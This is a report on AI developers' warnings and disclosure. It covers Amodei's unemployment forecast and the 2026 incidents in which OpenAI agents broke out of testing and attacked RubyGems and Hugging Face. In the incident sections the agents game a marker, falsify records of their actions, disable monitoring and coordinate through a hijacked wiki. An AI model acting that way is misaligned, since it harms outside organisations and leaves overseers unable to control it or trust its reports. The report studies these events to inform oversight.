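Although officials supported regulation in general, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between the two years in their views on any specific policy, from stronger antitrust law to a requirement that AI systems be safe and fair before people use them. Most of the officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, and about half felt too poorly informed to do so. An official in that position can easily support regulation without knowing what form it should take.

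Hatz and colleagues cite counts showing that members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as in 2022, but only 14 became law. Several of the new state laws dealt with police use of AI, automated profiling or faked political advertisements, while others set up groups to study the technology. These are mostly the present harms that critics had expected talk of extinction to push aside. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law, so at the end of 2023 the American companies whose leaders had signed the statement faced few binding domestic rules on AI beyond the executive order.

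## Dario Amodei's forecast of white-collar job losses

In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar (office and professional) jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The extinction statement that he and other executives had signed two years earlier gave no probability or date, so it is hard to see how anyone could judge it right or wrong.

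In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%, slightly lower than when he spoke. Employers have been hiring fewer young people for office work, and AI may be part of the reason, but the losses so far are much smaller than the ones he described. His forecast runs until May 2030.

### What Amodei told Axios

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives the figures in its reporters' words, not in a quotation from Amodei. It says AI "could" have these effects and attaches no probability. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei imagined a future with a cure for cancer, economic growth of 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". About 41% of Americans aged 16 and over already have no job, mostly because they are retired, studying or looking after family, so he can't have meant that literally. The unemployment rate counts only people who want work and have recently looked for it.

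Amodei said that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and he thought most workers had no idea. The reporters wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told them of the same concern.

Anthropic tests its models before release, and its Economic Index tracks what tasks customers use Claude for. But the number of jobs lost also depends on how fast companies adopt AI, whether cheaper services attract more customers, and what people do after losing a job. Amodei's duty to be honest therefore applies more clearly to what his models can do than to the unemployment rate.

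Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting the coding skills of his company's latest model, and he acknowledged the contradiction. He wanted people who suspected hype to ask, "what if they're right?" That is a fair argument for preparing, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true. He also suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models, and pointed out that this was not in his economic interest.

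### Replies from Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accepted that AI would change everyone's job and remove some, but argued that companies usually hire more people when they become more productive. Whether they do depends on how much demand grows when costs fall. Huang sells chips to most of the large AI developers, so his business would suffer if fear of unemployment led to rules that slowed them down.

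LeCun, who was still at Meta, sided with Huang. He has long held that AI will not put large numbers of people permanently out of work, and that questions about jobs should go to economists instead of computer scientists. That is good advice, but it applies to his own opinion as much as to Amodei's. He also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, so he expects less of the technology. Meta competed with Anthropic, and LeCun has since founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, which gives him a reason to play down what language models can do.

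OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the same month, at a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork, that his company worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence of them replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Amodei's forecast was about 2026 to 2030, so this could not refute it, but it did show how far he was relying on expectations about future models. OpenAI also sells to employers, few of whom want their staff to see its products as a threat.

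Axios contrasted Amodei's warning with an essay from the previous September in which OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. The example illustrates long-run gains well, but those gains are little comfort to workers who have just lost their jobs.

### How the forecast changed in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could "displace" or disrupt half of these jobs in one to five years. The figure and the period were unchanged, but Axios had written "wipe out", and a disrupted job may still exist. His discussion of the labour market gave no unemployment rate, and he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

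In the essay, Amodei compared AI with the mechanization of farming. Machines first took over parts of the work, and a farmer who used them for 90% of it could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then people could find work in factories and later in offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. He argued that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. It also affects many kinds of mental work at once, so a graduate who can't find a job in finance may not find one in law or consulting either. Developers can also train the next model on whatever the current one does badly, which removes the gaps that used to leave work for people.

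Much depends on that last claim, because if most jobs keep some part that AI does badly, people can specialise in it and the 90% stage could last for decades. Amodei conceded that companies adopt new technology slowly, so he allowed up to five years, even though he suspected that AI capable of most jobs would arrive much sooner.

In May 2026 Amodei seemed to soften his forecast, though the change was smaller than it looked. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei had invoked the Jevons paradox at an event with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The paradox is a 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased total coal use by making coal cheaper to use. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill their time. Lichtenberg thought that he had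 either changed his mind or found talk of a bloodbath too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But Amodei had made the same argument in January, as a description of the stage before the collapse, and in May he again warned that AI's speed could cause "big disruption".

By June, Amodei was stressing the danger again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss no matter what anyone did. He said his warnings were meant to help governments and companies adapt, and that he did not want to be a "prophet of doom".

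Then Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an analysis that found no material effect of AI on US unemployment. According to a July article in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026), McCrory compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that customers automate with Claude to workers whose jobs include few. Unemployment had not risen more in the first group. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

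The two men do not strictly contradict each other, because McCrory was writing about the present and the next twelve months, and Amodei about a period that ends in 2030. But people who had heard only Amodei would have had a more alarming picture than his company's data supported. Anthropic deserves credit for letting its economist say so. In September, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), the company outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market, with up to a fifth of white-collar jobs lost in four years. That is a share of all white-collar jobs, not only entry-level ones, so it can't be compared directly with Amodei's original forecast.

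### What 10% to 20% unemployment would mean

Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official figures, lists 6.9 million unemployed Americans in November 2026 and an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which implies a labour force of roughly 170 million. At the forecast unemployment rate of 10% to 20%, about 17 million to 34 million people would be unemployed, or 10 million to 27 million more than in November 2026.

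Losing half of the entry-level office jobs might not be enough to produce those numbers. For that loss to add 10 million people to the unemployed, there would have to be 20 million such jobs, even if everyone who lost one stayed unemployed. The core white-collar industries, such as finance and professional services, employ only about 32 million Americans at all levels of seniority. Either senior staff would have to lose their jobs too, or the newly unemployed would have to cut their spending so much that shops and restaurants laid people off.

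The arithmetic works more easily with a broader definition of white-collar work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that about 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business and financial occupations. Adding office support and sales raises the share to about 81%. But the professional category includes nurses and teachers, whom few people would expect AI to replace by 2030. Amodei's examples in 2025 were technology, finance, law and consulting, and neither he nor Axios defined entry-level white-collar jobs precisely enough to count them.

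### What the labour market shows

The best-known evidence of harm to young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper uses monthly records of millions of workers up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It sorts occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compares workers of different ages within the same firms so that a firm's general troubles don't distort the result. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Jobs declined mainly where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

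In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed since the release of ChatGPT. It had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and some of the shift had begun before ChatGPT existed. The lab concluded that AI had not discernibly disrupted the labour market as a whole. The two results are compatible, because workers in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a fall of 13% among them would barely show in the total. But both results are now more than a year old, and companies use much more capable models today.

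In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers retrain, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had mostly never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was between 3% and 8% below its average since 2021. The share was almost unchanged in the wider economy.

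These are real losses for the people who would have had the jobs. But even if AI caused all 1.5 million losses and all of those people were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher.

The latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026), are harder to interpret than the 4.0% unemployment rate suggests. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and that revisions had taken 78,000 off the totals for September and October. Unemployment still fell because people left the labour force. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. If all of those million people were still looking for work, the unemployment rate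 would be about 4.6%, so including discouraged workers would not bring it close to 10%.

Economists disagreed about whether the November report was bad news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", since almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment steady. But wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, which one would not expect if employers were desperate for staff.

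### Why missing hires are hard to attribute to AI

A laid-off worker can say who dismissed them and sometimes why, but a manager's decision not to advertise a job may leave no record. Economists have to estimate how many jobs there would have been, and the answer depends heavily on the years they use for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, projected the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 forward and found white-collar employment about 3 million jobs short, twice the gap in the later estimate.

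Whatever its size, the gap may have causes other than AI. The November report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, when companies, especially in technology, hired more people than they turned out to need. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Jobs & Hiring Trends Report* (2026) adds unsettled tariffs, falling immigration and record uncertainty about economic policy.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies could not have reorganised their work around AI within weeks, so something else must have started the decline. The same industries have continued to produce more with fewer people, which could be because AI has since taken over some of the work or because they had too many staff in 2022.

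The Stanford comparison deals with some of these problems, since high interest rates should affect a firm's older and younger employees alike. It doesn't deal with all of them, because firms that want to save money often stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. McCrory's comparison leaves out unemployed graduates who have never had a job, because official surveys assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. He noted separately that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had softened, as the Stanford economists had found.

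Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would provide more convincing evidence. If each firm began hiring fewer juniors soon after it adopted AI, and not before, interest rates would be a poor explanation.

### What the warning may have cost, and what it prompted

Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Axios wrote in May 2025 that chief executives everywhere were discussing whether to pause new job listings until they knew what AI could do. Axios' own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. Two days later, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) pointed out that if such predictions proved wrong, companies that had acted on them would have caused massive disruption for nothing, and that some were already backtracking. Forecasts like Amodei's could therefore have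 caused some of the missing jobs. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and executives have heard similar predictions from many people, so nobody could fairly attribute a specific number of lost jobs to one interview.

The forecast may also harm students. Wildavsky argues in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates* (2026) that a bachelor's degree still pays off. If he is right, a school-leaver who gave up on university because of the forecast could earn less for decades. To measure this harm, researchers would have to separate students deterred by predictions about AI from those deterred by seeing recent graduates struggle to find work. If the forecast proves false, it could also damage trust in later warnings, as false tornado alarms seem to, but the public can't fairly call it false before 2030.

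Some preparation for job losses has begun. RAISE US started work in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training. Its first partners included state officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners, so AI developers have ties to one of the two groups behind the November report. The same month, President Trump told reporters that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this Amodei prompted, because layoffs and other people's predictions were also in the news.

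The plan most clearly connected to his warning comes from his own company, Anthropic, whose *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties its proposals for government action to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for the public. At about 10%, governments would extend unemployment benefits and might regulate how fast firms replace people. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, they would consider new taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

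This is a sensible way to act on an uncertain forecast, because the most expensive measures are held back until there is evidence of the danger. Better statistics, which are also part of the framework, cost so little that even a small chance of mass unemployment would justify them. The weakness is in the trigger. If AI mainly stops young people from being hired, and some of them give up looking, the unemployment rate may stay low while the harm grows. Anthropic recognises this and advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation too.

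### Grading the forecast in 2030

Read literally, the forecast can hardly be wrong, because it says only that these losses "could" happen. It is fairer to treat it as a prediction that they would happen and to check the two numbers separately. The period should run from the interview to the end of May 2030. Amodei repeated "1–5 years" in January 2026, but restarting the period with each repetition would keep postponing the deadline. The cut-offs below are matters of judgment, and it is better to choose them before the result is known.

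| Verdict by May 2030 | Unemployment | Entry-level white-collar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% or more for at least three months, mostly because of AI | At least 40% below the number expected without AI |
| Wrong | Never above 7% | Less than 20% below |
| Undecided | A peak between 7% and 10%, or a higher one with a disputed cause | Between 20% and 40% below, or no credible estimate |

A recession unrelated to AI could push unemployment to 10%, and that should not count as confirming Amodei's forecast. He could also be right about entry-level jobs but wrong about unemployment, if young people found other work.

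On the evidence so far, the 10% and 20% unemployment figures both look too high, but it is too early to call them wrong. To reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about 250,000 every month from now. That has happened before, when unemployment went from 5% to 10% in less than two years after the end of 2007. Reaching 20% would take a rise of about 660,000 a month for almost three and a half years, which would be far outside modern experience.

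Amodei could have made his forecast much easier to grade by giving a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave mass unemployment a 20% chance would score 0.04 if it never came and 0.64 if it did, and someone who gave it 80% would score the reverse. A single score proves little, but a developer who published several such forecasts a year would soon have a record that outsiders could check. McCrory's prediction is easier to check than Amodei's because it has a short deadline. By July 2027 it should be clear whether unemployment has risen noticeably, although if it has, economists will still have to work out whether AI was the cause.

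## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and the staff who spoke out

Amodei's forecast about jobs concerned harm that might arrive by 2030, but OpenAI's AI agents have already caused harm. Between May and July 2026, some of them attacked or misused other organisations' computers, which nobody had asked them to do. An agent is a model that works through a long task largely by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI runs very large numbers of agents when it trains and tests new models.

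People outside OpenAI were the first to report each of these incidents. OpenAI came forward about the most serious one, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, within a day of tracing the attack to its own tests. It publicly acknowledged the others only after independent researchers had linked them to the company in September. By then, according to press reports, some OpenAI employees had known about one of them for weeks.

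### Who told the public, and when

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software repository | 11 and 12 May, with smaller batches later | Unclear | 12 May: RubyGems reported an attack by someone unknown. 11 September: researchers and Reuters linked it to OpenAI |
| DSEwiki, a German programmers' wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | 4 September: researchers and Reuters. OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
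| At least ten other websites | Unclear | Unclear | September: researchers, through Reuters |
| Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets | Mainly 11 to 13 July | 20 July, though one team had seen early signs of similar behaviour in late May | 16 July: Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown AI agent. 21 July: OpenAI said that its models were responsible |

RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. Researchers believe that OpenAI's agents flooded it with packages, some of them malicious, while collecting public information from British local government websites. At the time it looked like an ordinary attack, and Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described malicious code aimed at the repository's own developers. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026),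 three researchers from the Nightingale Collective later counted more than 2,000 packages submitted on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious ones and kept new registrations closed until 16 May.

The evidence linking the RubyGems attack to OpenAI is strong but incomplete. Hundreds of the package names contained "oai", but anyone could have chosen those names. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the packages' behaviour more convincing, because they fetched similar files in similar ways to agents that OpenAI had already admitted were its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were retrieving public information for harmless tasks. RubyGems said the available evidence could not establish whether AI agents had made the packages. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents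 to RubyGems Attack*, reported on 15 September that OpenAI was looking into the reported link.

The researchers said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison thought that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records months later, or it knew and kept quiet. The first would be a failure to assess and the second a failure to disclose. Some of the packages tried to exploit a security flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. RubyGems found no sign that the attempts had worked, but a developer that knew about them in May could have helped to fix the flaw two months sooner.

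### Eleven weeks of silence about the wiki

DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents began using it to exchange test answers and advice on evading their restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts in total. A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. On 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco looked at the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

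The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but any other explanation would require a remarkable coincidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. If it knew on 21 June, it waited about eleven weeks to tell the public, and did so only after Reuters had published the story.

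OpenAI explained that "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", to discuss in technical publications. Misalignment here means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The company had regarded the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, and the wiki incident as another example of a tendency it had already described in research. That approach is reasonable for strange behaviour inside a company's own systems, but it is a poor reason for not telling a website's owners that the company's agents have covered their site in posts, particularly while a volunteer is clearing up after them.

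Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that the company had refused to answer. American law did not require OpenAI to report the wiki incident, but EU law requires developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

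After the story broke, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This was a real improvement, but the framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should cover the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

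### What OpenAI missed before Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when hundreds of agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data.

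An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on the 20th. OpenAI announced this promptly, on the 21st, but gave few details. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and other AI executives were calling for more detail.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an improvised message board and going online without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI wrote on its website that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in the technical report it published the same day, which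 Forlini quotes.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A warning from the team that saw the behaviour in May to the people running the July tests would probably have protected Hugging Face better than any public statement. Publicity about the wiki in June might still have helped, by making the problem harder for anyone at OpenAI to overlook.

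### Anthropic and Meta report their own cases

Days after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and Meta models already had internet access, which someone had given them deliberately or by mistake, while OpenAI's agents had found their own way online. All three companies had removed safeguards on purpose to see what the models could do.

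The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure made the other two easier, either because rivals went back to check their own tests or because admitting to a break-in was less embarrassing after another company had admitted to one. There was probably plenty to find, since The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A public tally is a bad way to rank developers by safety, because a company that publishes many incidents may be looking harder than one that publishes none.

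### What METR saw

OpenAI asked METR, the independent evaluator, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access. OpenAI first offered them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for six days in all. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its experiments.

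OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The investigators could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the early signs in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, and how OpenAI had investigated the affair. METR therefore could not say when the company should have known. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

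Within those limits, METR corrected earlier accounts of the attack's scale and motive. People had assumed that one or two agents carried it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marker.

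The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. This may be the most important finding for anyone who relies on developers to report problems, because developers learn what their agents did largely by reading those records.

METR's analysis has weaknesses of its own. Three people could not read all the material, or anything close to it, so they handed much of it to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Critics were more concerned about independence. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI’s discretion" and that METR had to stay on good terms with the company to keep that access.

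METR largely conceded the point about incentives. It wrote that it depends on good relations with developers, that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which counts in METR's favour. The restrictions probably affected which questions METR could ask more than what it concluded. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. In *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, Franzen (2026) reported this pledge alongside Amodei's call for a slowdown.

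### California's lawsuit

Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security deceived the public. He argues that the resulting danger to infrastructure, institutions and people makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely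 foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

Bonta also wrote that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new reporting framework. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

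Pusateri was right that other laboratories have the problem, and Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support him. But this is a limited defence, because a common practice can still be careless, as the court decided about tugboats without radios. OpenAI's admission about late May also gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, although seeing one agent misuse a message board is far from predicting that 700 would attack another company. Whether OpenAI deceived anyone will depend on what it promised and what it knew at the time.

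Other developers may conclude from the lawsuit that candour invites legal action, since some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. A court could reduce this risk by punishing unsafe conduct and false promises while giving a company credit for reporting problems early. Letting developers escape liability for whatever they admit would be worse.

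### The right to warn

According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. That denial does not cover the allegation about executives, which outsiders cannot check.

Employees had raised the general problem two years earlier. The signatories of the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to commit to four things:

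- not to forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by taking away money or shares that people have already earned
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism in which staff can discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

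The request about criticism came from recent experience at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For some, these shares were most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the letter, had refused the agreement and expected to forfeit his shares. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then released most former employees from the agreements.

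A threat like this can work even if nobody carries it out. It also suppresses more than secrets, since a non-disparagement agreement covers opinions and facts that are already public. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its training methods from competitors, but it is hard to see one in stopping a former safety researcher from calling it reckless.

The anonymous channel would have been the most useful of the four in the wiki case. Employees who thought OpenAI should own up could have told a regulator or an independent body without going to journalists. California has since passed a law giving AI whistleblowers some protection, but such protection is more useful when someone is responsible for receiving their reports.

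### A resignation at Anthropic and three dismissals at OpenAI

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in the second week of September 2026. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. He said that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

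Coxon gave a number and a time frame, unlike the company heads in the 2023 extinction statement. He also gave up his job, so it is harder to accuse him of advertising his employer's products. But he was judging where the industry is heading, and seeing unreleased models doesn't make anyone a reliable forecaster of extinction. Veiga notes that there is no widely accepted estimate. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about the danger, and Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood deserves.

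Resigning can show that an employee's concern is sincere, but it also removes a critic who could have objected to the company's next decision, and the person who leaves no longer has access to the evidence. An employee who stays can do more, provided the employer tolerates dissent.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating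 with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the researchers passed on, whether their managers had approved similar exchanges before, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same policy. An outside reviewer could find this out without publishing any of the disputed information.

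The timing was bad for OpenAI in any case, because less than a month earlier Altman had promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access will learn a lot from talking to staff, but staff will say little if they think they could be fired for it.

### When a warning would itself do harm

Developers sometimes have good reason to keep information confidential. They may hold customers' private data, details of an unfixed security flaw, or test results that would help someone make a weapon. An employee who published these to prove that a model was dangerous could cause the harm they meant to prevent. Companies might also respond to leaks by telling fewer employees about dangerous results, which would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

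The threshold for acting on an uncertain danger, C/(B + C), weighs the cost of a false alarm (C) against the harm that action prevents (B). Let L be the harm done by releasing the information itself. Unlike the cost of a false alarm, this harm occurs whether or not the warning is right. The threshold becomes

p > (C + L)/(B + C).

With the earlier figures of 1 for C and 20 for B, a confidential report to a competent regulator is still justified if the probability that the danger is real is only about 5%, because the report releases almost nothing that attackers could use. If publishing the full details would do 4 units of harm (L = 4), publication needs a probability of about 24%. If L is greater than B, the threshold is above 100%, so publishing would be wrong even if the danger were certain.

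People can often give a warning and leave out the harmful part. The public benefits from knowing that a model helped a tester with a dangerous experiment, but the model's instructions would mainly help someone who wants to repeat it. Delaying publication also helps. OpenAI told the supplier of its package software about a flaw the agents had exploited, and described the attack publicly later. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 and paraphrase others, and readers could still follow the argument.

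The wiki is an easy case by this standard. The agents had posted on a public site that anyone could read and edit, so OpenAI could have told the site's owners and the public that the posts came from its tests without helping attackers. Hugging Face was a harder case, because publishing a detailed account before anyone had fixed the flaws could have led to more break-ins, but that was no reason to delay saying whose agents were responsible.

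The letter's request to protect people who publish confidential information is the hardest to grant. The employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and might be wrong about that or about the danger. A good response for companies that object is to make the other channels work. A researcher who can speak freely to an outside evaluator who is bound by the same duty of confidence has little reason to call a newspaper. If the company punishes that conversation too, the researcher can only leak, resign or say nothing.

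## Compulsory disclosure: safety laws and company filings

Until recently, AI developers in the United States mostly decided for themselves which dangers to make public. In January 2026, California began requiring the largest ones to publish safety plans and report the worst incidents to the state. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Companies that sell shares to the American public have long had to tell investors about important risks, including those from AI.

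These laws have produced more disclosure, but large gaps remain. California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A study of 1,901 AI incidents found that companies had told investors about the type of harm involved in only half the cases, and almost never when the harm fell on society at large. Compulsory warnings can also become so general that readers learn nothing from them.

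### What California requires

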